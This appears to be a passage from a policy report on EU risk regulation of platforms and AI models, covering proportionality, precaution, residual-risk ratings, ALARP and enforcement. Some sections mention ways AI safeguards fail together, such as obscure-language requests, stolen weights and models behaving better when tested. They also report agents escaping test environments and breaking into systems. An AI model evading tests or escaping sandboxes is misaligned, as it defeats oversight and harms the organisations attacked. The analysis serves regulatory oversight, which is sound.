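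Teenagers have rights on both sides of the balance, since they have an interest in sleeping but also in reading the news and talking to friends. Turning off notifications restricts those freedoms much less than locking teenagers out of an app at 11 p.m., so a court might accept the milder measure and reject the lockout even if the lockout helped them sleep more.

### Testing a measure against Harm B

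No EU court appears to have ruled on a catastrophic risk from AI. The systemic-risk duties in the AI Act have applied only since August 2025, and the cases on the precautionary principle concern very different technologies. We can therefore only infer how judges would treat a measure against Harm B.

They would first need evidence that the risk was more than conjecture. Forecasts alone might not be enough, but AI models have matched expert virologists in tests, and the largest laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive. Under *Pfizer* and *Gowan*, inconclusive studies of a specific danger can justify action, so a risk like Harm B would probably qualify. Loss of control is a harder case because, although tests in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions support precautions against similar incidents, a court might regard an argument that such actions will end in human extinction as conjecture.

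Suppose a law requires AI models sold in the EU to refuse detailed questions about how viruses are grown and modified. Half of all potential attackers would otherwise use those models, the refusals stop 40 per cent of them, and a quarter of the people stopped give up instead of finding help elsewhere. The yearly probability of the catastrophe falls by

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

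That is 5 per cent of the risk, or 500 expected life-years a year. If everyone who was stopped found another model, the law would achieve nothing and fail the suitability step. Nobody can test this with a six-month trial, because the people whose behaviour matters are rare and hide what they are doing. But the hormone companies in *Fedesa* made a similar argument, predicting a black market, and it failed. Judges who look only for manifest errors would probably uphold the virology rule even if some attackers might evade it.

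Necessity would depend on whether a narrower rule worked as well. Providers might let verified scientists ask the forbidden questions, or block instructions for making a pathogen while still explaining how vaccines work. In recital (f) of the Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues recommend targeted methods like these, which reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, though they admit that such precision takes more technical effort. A provider could argue that a crude filter was necessary because a precise one did not yet exist, but could no longer argue this once somebody had built one.

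The balance step is where the size of Harm B could overwhelm everything else. Suppose the law costs €5 billion a year in delayed medical research. Compared with a €1 trillion catastrophe, that seems modest. But the law lowers the yearly probability by only 1 in 20,000, so its expected benefit is

1/20,000 × €1 trillion = €50 million a year,

a hundredth of its cost. The formula in *Amazon* compares the importance of the aim with the seriousness of the interference and does not mention how much the measure reduces the probability of harm. A judge who followed it literally could accept almost any restriction to prevent a sufficiently terrible event.

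Two features of EU law work against this. Under *Digital Rights Ireland*, an extremely important aim cannot make an indiscriminate measure necessary, and Article 52(1) protects the essence of every right regardless of what is at stake. The Charter also protects scientific research, so universities would have a stronger case than a company that had only lost sales. These limits would stop the worst excesses, but not a law that is moderately intrusive, fairly well targeted and almost useless. For such a law, judges would have to ask how much risk it removes.

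Recital (c) of the Code says that the scrutiny a provider applies, particularly the detail of its documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. This is a broader use of proportionality than in *Fedesa*, where the principle protects a company against excessive demands, because under the Code a company should also make a greater effort when the risk is greater. However, a provider cannot calculate the right effort when the probability of the risk may be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

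Recital (g) applies precaution to such cases, where scientific data are missing or too poor for a complete assessment. The only stated consequence is that providers identifying systemic risks should take account of where current trends in the adoption and development of AI models are leading. A provider therefore cannot leave Harm B off its list just because today's models fall slightly short of enabling it. The recital does not specify which safeguards the provider must then adopt, or how much medical research it may sacrifice for safety.

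### Whether precaution covers uncertain harm to minors

The precautionary principle also applies to harms that are not catastrophic. The neonicotinoid restrictions protected bees, and the Commission acted against BSE after only ten known cases of the human disease. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but the courts have long applied it to human health, which includes the mental health of children. Article 34 of the DSA also covers "foreseeable" negative effects, so a platform cannot wait until a harm is certain to assess it.

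The evidence on social media probably meets the *Pfizer* standard too. Large experiments have found small improvements in adults who stopped using Facebook or Instagram, and researchers disagree about the effect on teenagers. This is scientific uncertainty about a specific danger. That danger is at least as well documented as the hormonal effects in *Gowan*, although the effect on an average teenager may be very small.

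In *Artegodan*, the court put health ahead of economic interests, but the case concerned the sale of diet pills, so it did not decide whether uncertain health risks also come before freedom of expression or privacy. A rule against endless scrolling mostly affects a company's business and how it presents content, so the pesticide cases are a fairly good guide to it. Removing lawful videos about dieting, or checking the age of every adult, affects people's rights much more directly, and a court would have to examine more closely whether the measure was necessary under Article 52(1).

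Defenders of stronger measures can cite Article 24 of the Charter, which makes the child's best interests a primary consideration but does not settle what those interests are. A 15-year-old who is depressed because of an app may need the opposite measures from one who has found her only friends there. Precaution can justify starting with changes that are easy to reverse, such as muting notifications at night, while researchers study the effects of stricter ones.

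### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. This version requires regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. But regulation also creates possible risks. Restricting a drug may deprive patients of a cure, and banning nuclear power may lead to more pollution from coal. The principle then forbids both action and inaction, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks it seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

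In the two running examples, age checks might protect children's sleep but expose their families to data theft, and refusing questions about viruses might stop an attacker but delay a vaccine. A regulator who forbade anything that posed a conceivable danger would have to forbid both using each measure and doing without it.

However, EU courts do not apply the strong version of the principle. They let authorities act against a specific risk if a scientific assessment supports doing so, the measure is proportionate, and the authority considers the consequences of both acting and waiting. The authority must also revise the measure when better evidence arrives. In *Pfizer*, the court excluded the purely speculative risks that make the contradiction easy to produce, and BASF won its case because the Commission had not considered the consequences of acting. Sunstein accepts a weak version, under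 which a lack of conclusive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate.

This bounded version escapes the contradiction but gives less guidance than its supporters sometimes suggest. If scientists have documented uncertain dangers on both sides, the principle allows a regulator to choose either, and light judicial review will usually uphold the choice. The Court of Justice's vice-president had to weigh two such harms when Amazon asked to suspend, until the judgment, its duty to publish advertising information. He accepted that the company would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm without a suspension. Tweakers' *EU-Hof* reports that he still refused, because a suspension might delay the DSA's full benefits for years and allow an online environment that threatens fundamental rights to continue. A presumption in favour of caution would not have shown him which choice was the cautious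 one.

Later review is also more useful for Harm A, where a six-month trial can show whether a measure works, than for Harm B, where ten years without a pandemic would show almost nothing about the virology rule. Those years also would not make the original decision unlawful if the courts reason as they did in October 2026 about the adult site Stripchat. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the judges assessed the site's designation on the user figures available at the time, although the company later produced a figure below the threshold.

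A restriction meant to be provisional could therefore last for decades unless regulators review it using evidence that does accumulate, such as new laboratory trials and counts of near misses. An expiry date can force such a review, but who must justify renewal depends on whether the approval or the restriction expires. Fenarimol's approval ended after 18 months, so the manufacturer had to show that the product deserved more time. If the virology rule lapsed after 18 months, the regulator would have to show why AI models should continue to refuse.

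## Residual-risk ratings after mitigation

Once a safeguard is in force, an assessor has to rate the risk that remains. In its simplest form, the calculation is

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness),

where effectiveness is the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent. If muting notifications at night prevents 40 per cent of Harm A, minors still lose 6,000 of the 10,000 life-years a year. If safeguards on AI models stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise lead to Harm B, its yearly probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and its expected loss falls from 10,000 life-years a year to 10.

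A platform can check its figure for Harm A by measuring the harm again, but a developer cannot do this for Harm B, so it bases its estimate on tests of the safeguards and on an argument that real attackers will do no better than the testers did.

For a widespread harm, the inherent risk is often harder to establish than the residual risk. A platform's surveys and view counts measure what gets past its existing filters and moderators, and it would have to stop using them to observe the inherent risk. X describes its inherent ratings as a "hypothetical scenario" without safeguards, but it bases them partly on user reports and enforcement actions, which depend on those safeguards.

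An assessor who measures inherent risk with safeguards already in place can count those safeguards twice. Suppose 100,000 abusive posts would reach users without filters, and the filters stop 80,000. If the assessor treats the 20,000 posts that users see as the inherent risk and then subtracts 80 per cent for the filters, the assessor gets a residual risk of 4,000 posts instead of the correct 20,000.

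### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous questions, adds a filter that checks what users ask, and adds another that checks what the model answers. Each stops 90 per cent of attempts. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

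But the safeguards may have a weakness in common. If the developer trained all three on the same examples of dangerous questions, a request in an obscure language might defeat them together. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without either filter and train away the refusals. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as with the reactor pumps that shared a power supply. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all three safeguards fail together:

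0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1 per cent.

That is 51 times as many successful attempts. The remaining expected loss from Harm B would be about 510 life-years a year instead of 10, and nearly all of it would come from the shared weakness. A fourth safeguard that also stopped 90 per cent of attempts would lower the share of attempts that succeed only from 5.1 per cent to 5.0. Cutting the chance of a joint failure from 5 per cent to 1 would lower that share to 1.1 per cent, so the developer should look for shared weaknesses before adding another layer.

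Testing three safeguards separately won't reveal a weakness they share. Each could let through 10 per cent of attempts in its own test, half of them because of the shared weakness, and the three together would still let through 5 per cent. The developer has to attack the complete system. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the share that succeeds.

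However, the limit holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do. Three thousand variations on one trick are closer to one independent trial than to three thousand. A determined attacker may also spend months looking for a method the testers missed, and that method may then work every time.

### Scores for having a process

Platforms seldom publish a percentage for how effective their safeguards are. X gives its safeguards a control-strength score and multiplies it by the inherent-risk score to get the residual risk. In its 2025 assessment, it graded the safeguards for both public health and gender-based violence as "defined", which lowered the risk to public health from medium to low and the risk of gender-based violence from high to medium.

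X justified the grade mainly by saying that its measures were well documented and repeatable, but a procedure can be both and still find only one abusive image in ten. X also considers effectiveness, and it judged its safeguards against gender-based violence to be operating effectively. Yet it acknowledged in the same passage that it had no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity, so it depended on user reports. In late December 2025, four months after the date on X's report, Grok began producing sexualised images of real people in very large numbers. The rating described the service in June 2025 and could not have covered this surge, but the surge shows how quickly a change to the product can make a residual rating obsolete.

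X's residual rating for elections and civic discourse was the only one to improve that year. X attributed this partly to better safeguards and partly to "a more refined evaluation of the risks". Readers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement reflects lower risk on the platform rather than a change in scoring.

TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights "Medium" in 2025. ECNL, the civil society group that reviewed three years of these assessments, found no substantive explanation of how TikTok chose that rating. TikTok lists the five rights it considers most relevant but does not show how severely or how often its service affects each one. "Medium" could mean a moderate effect on all five, or a serious effect on free expression and hardly any on the rest.

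When platforms do publish figures on how well their safeguards work, the figures often cover too little. X reported that users appealed against about 2 per cent of the labels it uses to restrict the reach of posts, and that 1 per cent of those appeals succeeded. It interpreted this as roughly 99 per cent accuracy. ECNL objects that the figure covers only one kind of label and does not measure how well X prevents illegal content from spreading. The figure also leaves out posts that X should have labelled but didn't, and wrong labels that users did not contest.

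TikTok claims that its automated moderation is over 98 per cent accurate. ECNL compares this claim with the results of appeals in the first half of 2025, when TikTok restored about 1.3 million of the 3 million items users complained about, or 43 per cent. Both figures could be true. If a platform made 100 million decisions and 2 per cent were wrong, users could successfully appeal against 1.3 million of the 2 million mistakes. But 98 per cent accuracy would then still mean a very large number of wrongful removals, and TikTok does not explain in its assessment how these affect free expression.

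### What auditors and the Commission found

Every platform covered by the DSA's systemic-risk duties must also pay for a yearly independent audit. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2025) found that every audit report it compared was positive with comments, negative, or a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it was partly comparing its own work with its competitors'.

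The sharpest disagreement in the 2026 reports concerns the online marketplace AliExpress, which rated its risk of fraud as "very low". Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. Fraud and product safety are somewhat different risks, since a toy can be dangerous even if the seller describes it honestly. But selling a counterfeit as genuine is fraud, and it is hard to see how that risk could be very low if nobody has shown that the safeguards against it work.

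On 20 July 2026, the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, the company had overestimated how well its system found and removed these products, and had not properly considered whether it had enough moderators for the workload. Its only quantitative indicator did not adequately measure whether the system kept illegal products from appearing or coming back in a similar form.

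The Commission's staff ran their own tests and found that the site had recommended or advertised many illegal products before effectively removing them, and that some stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them. Sellers could also avoid stricter checks by listing a product in the wrong category. The decision relied on the company's assessments for 2023 and 2024, so it does not directly refute the "very low" rating of 2026. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it ignored a "sound risk management framework" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*).

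The Commission could disprove the company's estimate because illegal products are a prevalence harm and anyone can search a shop for them. Jahangir adds that the European Board for Digital Services found that outsiders consistently identified risks that platforms' own assessments had missed. Outsiders have no comparable way to catch an error in a rating for Harm B.

Auditors sometimes reject a platform's reasoning. Pornhub refused to verify the ages of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger their privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

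In 2026, however, many auditors gave no opinion on areas that regulators were investigating. Scott and Jahangir report that KPMG declined to judge TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency and its tools for reporting illegal content, while Deloitte excluded seven risks at the online shop Shein. The auditors explained that regulators had more detailed information that the auditors could not obtain. This caution is understandable, but it removes the independent check where doubts about a platform are greatest. The Commission preliminarily found TikTok's design addictive in February 2026, and in July it also preliminarily found that minors' accounts were not safe enough, partly because any minor can make an account public (European Commission, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). An auditor could still have reported what it had tested itself and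 left the legal conclusion to the Commission.

Ratings have also become harder to compare over time. In 2026, Meta changed how it ranks its risks and merged its reports on Facebook and Instagram, which shortened them by 45 per cent. TikTok, Bing, Pornhub, XVideos and Shein also reworked their scoring. If a residual rating falls from medium to low in the year the method changes, readers can't tell whether users are safer. A company could solve this by scoring one year under both methods.

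### Safety tools that few teenagers use

Companies may know much more about their safeguards than they publish. Chapman and Steinberg's study, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, includes internal figures on how many people use Meta's and TikTok's safety tools. Many of these tools had hardly any users, so they could protect very few people.

| Tool | Share using it |
|---|---|
| TikTok, daily screen-time reminder (on by default) | 77–91% of users |
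| TikTok, screen-time breaks | About 1.5% of users |
| TikTok, sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% of users |
| Instagram, Take a Break | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram, parental supervision | 0.38% of young US users |
| Facebook, parental supervision | 0.15% of minors |
| Instagram, "Not Interested" button | 0.029% of users |

These shares put a ceiling on effectiveness, because

reduction in harm = share of users protected × reduction for each of them.

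Suppose 1.8 per cent of the minors in Harm A used a sleep reminder and it restored all their lost sleep. The total would fall by 180 life-years a year, from 10,000 to 9,820, or by more if those users were the ones losing the most sleep. A default setting that reached 80 per cent of minors and restored only a twentieth of their lost sleep would save 400. Before launching Take a Break, Meta predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use it. In TikTok's internal surveys, between 20 and 59 per cent of users wanted more tools for managing their time, but an expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings.

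TikTok also limited how effective its tools could be. According to the lawsuits, a senior executive would accept a 5 per cent drop in the time that minors and excessive users spent on the app, and product teams tracked the tools against that figure. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day on TikTok, so a 5 per cent cut would reduce their use by about 12 minutes a day. If lost sleep fell in proportion to time on the app, a tool within this limit would leave at least 9,500 of the 10,000 life-years in Harm A.

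TikTok's separate video prompts to take a break did little to interrupt users. In one internal study, 91 per cent of users watched less than five seconds of the video. Another document suggests that Meta allowed changes to its ranking system to reduce a measure of safety by up to 0.24 per cent for teenagers, compared with 0.1 per cent for users in general. If that limit applied to each change separately, ten changes could reduce the measure by about 2.4 per cent for teenagers even if each stayed within the limit.

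Chapman and Steinberg note that most of the figures concern American users, that some are undated or older than the companies' current safeguards, and that Meta and TikTok have not yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. The figures therefore can't show that a particular rating in an EU assessment is wrong. But they show that both companies count how many people use a safeguard and test what it changes, so the companies could publish those results next to the rating.

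### How AI developers describe what remains

AI developers also summarise residual risk in a word or two. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" for its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Without numbers, this change could represent almost any increase. If "very low" meant a yearly probability below 1 in 100,000 and "low" meant anything from there to 1 in 1,000, the risk could have risen by a tenth or a hundredfold. A developer may also choose a higher label because it has become less confident in its earlier tests, in which case the older model may have been riskier than its label suggested.

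The Code of Practice requires much more than a label. Under Measure 7.2, a provider must justify in detail why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders contributed to the decision. Measure 7.3 requires the risk estimates and test results supporting that justification, a description of the safeguards and their limitations, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards and the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. That comparison corresponds to the difference between residual and inherent risk. The provider sends this material to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

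The requirement to state when the justification would fail is especially useful for a harm like B. A developer might write that its "low" rating assumes no known method defeats all its filters at once. If a researcher then finds such a method, the AI Office can tell that the rating no longer holds without waiting for a catastrophe.

Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the argument, but not whether the final probability is right. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed with the overall rating but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. That agreement is weaker support for the rating than it may seem, because two assessors can reach "very low" for different reasons, and either's reasons may be flawed.

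Tests of a model's behaviour can also suffer from common-cause failure. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, ten different tests may all be falsely reassuring, and multiplying their error rates would be as misleading as it was for the three safeguards. Incidents outside the tests partly address this problem, because unsanctioned actions like those AISI recorded in 2026 can show that a rating is too low. However, a year without incidents doesn't confirm that the rating is right.

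### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British health and safety law, an employer may have to reduce a risk further even after rating it acceptable. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) to mean that an employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers describe a risk that meets this standard as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

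The duty changes what an assessor has to ask about Harm B. Suppose the three safeguards with a shared weakness leave about 5.1 per cent of the original risk. At €100,000 per life-year, the expected cost of the remaining harm is €51 million a year, and a company might reasonably call the remaining risk "low". A new filter built on different data would cut the chance of a joint failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and the expected cost to €11 million a year. The filter itself would cost €60 million a year.

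Benefit: €51 million − €11 million = €40 million a year

Cost ÷ benefit: €60 million ÷ €40 million = 1.5

Under a rating system, the company could stop reducing the risk once it was rated "low". A plain cost-benefit test would also reject the filter, because it costs more than it saves. The British duty would probably require it, since a cost only one and a half times the benefit is hardly "grossly disproportionate". The duty probably would not require a filter costing €2 billion, 50 times the benefit. The Act sets no ratio, so cases between these two are open to argument.

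This calculation again needs a probability for Harm B. HSE, however, relies mostly on established good practice and asks for explicit calculations less often. It expects an employer to use the standard precautions for a hazard or show that its own are at least as good. An AI regulator could do the same. If most developers screen both questions and answers for dangerous biology, it could ask a developer that screens only questions to justify the difference, without the two having to agree on the yearly chance of a pandemic. A British employer that is prosecuted has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so doubt about that point counts against it.

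For Harm A, the duty would make it harder for platforms to rely on tools that nobody uses. A platform that already offered a sleep reminder would have to explain why it was not on by default. Lost advertising revenue would count as a cost, but the platform would have to weigh it against the sleep that minors would regain. A fixed limit of 5 per cent on lost screen time involves no such comparison.

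The duty can also leave a large risk in place. If no affordable safeguard could reduce Harm B further, its risk would be as low as reasonably practicable even at 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE therefore combines the duty with upper limits, such as 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people, which apply even if the operator has adopted every affordable safeguard.

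## Whether regulators attend to what they can count

An assessor can measure Harm A at almost every step, from the hours of sleep lost to the effect of muting notifications, while the figures for Harm B depend heavily on judgement. A regulator might therefore put more staff time, investigations and compulsory safeguards into A, although both harms have the same expected loss. This report uses "measurability bias" to mean a tendency to put more effort into the harm with better numbers when two harms have the same expected size. It would be a bias only if an extra euro did as much good against either harm.

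### Why numbers might attract effort

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe gave an early version of the argument in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He was attacking a proposal to let jurors use Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In one example, a palm print on a murder weapon matches the defendant's, and such prints match 1 person in 1,000. A juror who had thought the defendant 25 per cent likely to be guilty would multiply the odds of 1 to 3 by 1,000:

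1/3 × 1,000 ≈ 333 to 1, or a probability of 99.7 per cent.

The calculation leaves out the chance that the defendant touched the knife innocently or that someone framed him. Nobody has a number for either, and Tribe feared that jurors would neglect them in favor of the precise figure. Experiments have given him little support. David Faigman and A. J. Baglioni, in *Bayes' Theorem in the Trial Process* (1988), found that mock jurors gave statistical evidence less weight than the theorem prescribes. This finding may not apply to officials, who, unlike jurors, often have to fill in a cost-benefit table.

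Analysts may treat a blank in such a table as zero. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, describe how the economist Robert Hahn compiled data on 136 US regulations and assigned no benefit to dozens of them because the agencies had given no monetary value. One of these rules required oil tankers to have double hulls. Hahn argued that any other figure would be arbitrary and that using zero encourages agencies to supply better data. Masur and Posner reply that a reasoned guess is more justified than zero. They seem right, since zero is also a guess, and it is almost certainly wrong for double hulls.

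Officials may also focus on what they can count because their careers depend on it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for time, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the others.

A simplified example shows the cost. An official has 100 days to divide between Harm A and Harm B, and d days on either harm save 100 × √d life-years on average. An equal split saves the most:

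100 × (√50 + √50) ≈ 1,414 life-years.

Suppose superiors give full credit for savings in A but only a third of the credit for savings in B, because they can't verify them. The official then earns the most credit by spending 90 days on A and 10 on B:

100 × (√90 + √10) ≈ 1,265 life-years.

About 150 life-years are lost although the official works just as hard. Holmström and Milgrom discuss one remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to different people from the rest. The European Commission partly does this, since its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and another team enforces the DSA. But whoever divides the budget between the two teams may still favor the team with better figures.

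The third mechanism is the need to defend a decision in court. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against a limit on mercury from power plants, which would have cost $9.6 billion. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had valued the benefits of lower mercury at only about $5 million, all from protecting children whose mothers ate contaminated freshwater fish during pregnancy. It described other harms at length, including memory loss and heart disease, but put no monetary value on them. The Court's legal ground was that the EPA had not considered costs before deciding to regulate, but Masur and Posner think the 1,920 to 1 ratio of costs to benefits also had a significant effect on the judges.

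Fear of the courts can also discourage agencies from counting. Opponents can use an unfavourable estimate against the agency that published it, so Masur and Posner suspect that agencies sometimes call benefits unquantifiable when they could have estimated them.

### Unquantified benefits in American rules

Masur and Posner examined all 106 major rules that US federal agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. Major rules are those with an expected economic impact above $100 million.

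| What the agency quantified | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

Agencies issued 47 rules without any figure for the benefits, so a missing number does not prevent regulation, though it may limit how much regulators demand. The 36 rules with figures only for costs, leaving out four that reduced costs, had an average cost of about $150 million. The average was about $750 million for the 48 rules with some figures for both costs and benefits.

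This fivefold difference fits the claim, but high costs may lead to better numbers instead of the reverse, because an agency has more reason to pay for a careful study when a rule is expensive. The data also include only rules that agencies issued, and nobody has a list of the rules they abandoned for lack of figures, which would be the best evidence of measurability bias.

One of the unquantified rules dealt with a catastrophe. After the BP oil spill of 2010, the Department of the Interior tightened safety requirements for deepwater drilling. It noted that one catastrophic spill had occurred in 4,123 deepwater wells, but did not estimate how much the rule would reduce this risk or what preventing a spill was worth. By early 2013 the spill had cost BP $42.2 billion, which allows a rough calculation:

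1/4,123 × $42.2 billion ≈ $10.2 million per well.

Safeguards that reduced the chance of a spill by a tenth would be worth about $1 million per well. The department adopted the rule without such an estimate, presumably because everyone had just seen how much damage a spill could do.

A clear legal duty can also outweigh the numbers. The Department of Transportation required more training for airline co-pilots because Congress had ordered it to, even though the rule cost $312.7 million and had estimated benefits of $23 million. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) mentions an EPA rule with some unquantified risks. The agency supported the rule by citing a congressional policy of protecting the most vulnerable people.

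### What the Commission has pursued under the DSA

By early December 2026, the Commission had fined three platforms and made preliminary findings against several others. The table lists the main cases since December 2025 and the evidence publicly reported for each.

| Date | Company and subject | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | X: "verified" badges, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine | Internal documents, evidence from civil society |
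| Feb 2026 | TikTok: addictive design | Preliminary finding | Company data, scientific research, expert interviews |
| Mar 2026 | Four pornography sites: access by minors | Preliminary finding | Risk assessments, inspection of age checks |
| Apr 2026 | Meta: users under 13 | Preliminary finding | Risk assessments, outside estimates of how many children use the apps |
| May 2026 | Temu: illegal products | €200 million fine | A risk assessment with little information about Temu itself |
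| Jul 2026 | AliExpress: illegal products | €550 million fine | Company assessments, the Commission's own tests |
| Jul 2026 | TikTok: minors' accounts | Preliminary finding | Account settings |
| Nov 2026 | TikTok: "rabbit holes" of similar videos | Preliminary finding | Working of the feed and its controls |
| Nov 2026 | Meta: tools for reporting illegal content | Commitments accepted | Number of steps needed to make a report |
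| Dec 2026 | Meta: scam advertisements | Preliminary finding | Numbers of advertisements and views |

The Commission also made a preliminary finding in 2026 about addictive design on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's overview *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026).

Public accounts may leave out important evidence, because the Commission does not publish its investigation files. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, could analyse the decision on X only because a committee of the US House of Representatives had released it. According to the decision, X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a "verified" badge, too little to establish who the applicant was. This figure describes X's review process and does not measure harm. Alaphilippe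 (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, adds that the Commission relied on internal documents and several packages of evidence from civil society groups.

Only two of the cases in the table clearly involve a figure for how widespread a problem is. Jahangir's *EU Intensifies Child Safety Enforcement, Flags Gaps in Meta Age Checks* (2026) reports that the European Commission cited outside evidence that about 10 to 12 per cent of children under 13 use Facebook or Instagram. In the case on scams, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* refers to millions of deceptive advertisements with billions of views in the EU.

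Several other cases concern default settings and age checks, for which the Commission needs no prevalence figure. In the case on minors' TikTok accounts, the Commission objected that the feed can recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to strangers (Taştan Sevinç, 2026). An official can confirm this by opening a test account. Meta required 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content and has promised to reduce this to two, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The Commission could count the clicks without knowing how much illegal content went unreported.

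The record therefore better fits the loose claim that regulators act on failures they can prove, and it contradicts the strict claim that they act only on harms they can count. For example, regulators can easily check a default setting even when its effect on children is hard to measure.

The DSA also lets the Commission fault a company for not examining relevant figures. Digi24's *Comisia Europeană* reports the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. Because platforms must assess their risks, the Commission could make this objection without first calculating how much sleep minors had lost. The Code of Practice creates a similar opportunity for Harm B, since a provider that signs it must estimate the probability of catastrophe and justify the estimate.

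### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, an omission that is easy to check.

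Some of the safety questions followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked for more details in November, including how many incidents there were and where they had affected the EU.

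These incidents can be counted and are precursors of a loss of control, so the AI Office has been working on a catastrophic risk through the part of it that leaves a record. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in an October interview that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity and that AI-assisted bioweapons were a more serious danger for the future (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Measurability bias would produce this ranking, but so would a sincere judgement that cyberattacks are more likely.

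The AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone yet, but that is little evidence of its priorities, since fines can take years. According to the European Commission's list of enforcement actions, AliExpress received its first request for information in November 2023 and was fined 32 months later. At the same pace, a request sent in August 2026 would lead to a fine in April 2029.

Evidence about AI models is also harder to obtain. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission has since begun building secure environments to test models itself. If measurability bias is real, regulators should step up enforcement against the risks that better testing reveals, even if those risks stay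 the same.

### Other explanations for the record

Four other explanations fit much of the same record. First, the DSA is older. Its duties on the first very large platforms began in August 2023, three years before the AI Office could enforce anything, so a comparison of fines under the two laws mostly reflects this difference in age.

Regulators may also focus on some harms because the legal duties are clearer. Illegal products account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines. This is the strongest support in the record for measurability bias, since investigators can test a toy. But product law also clearly defines which toys are illegal, while no law sets a limit on how many sad videos can be shown in a row. Fine totals are also a poor measure of regulators' effort, because the maximum fine depends on a company's turnover.

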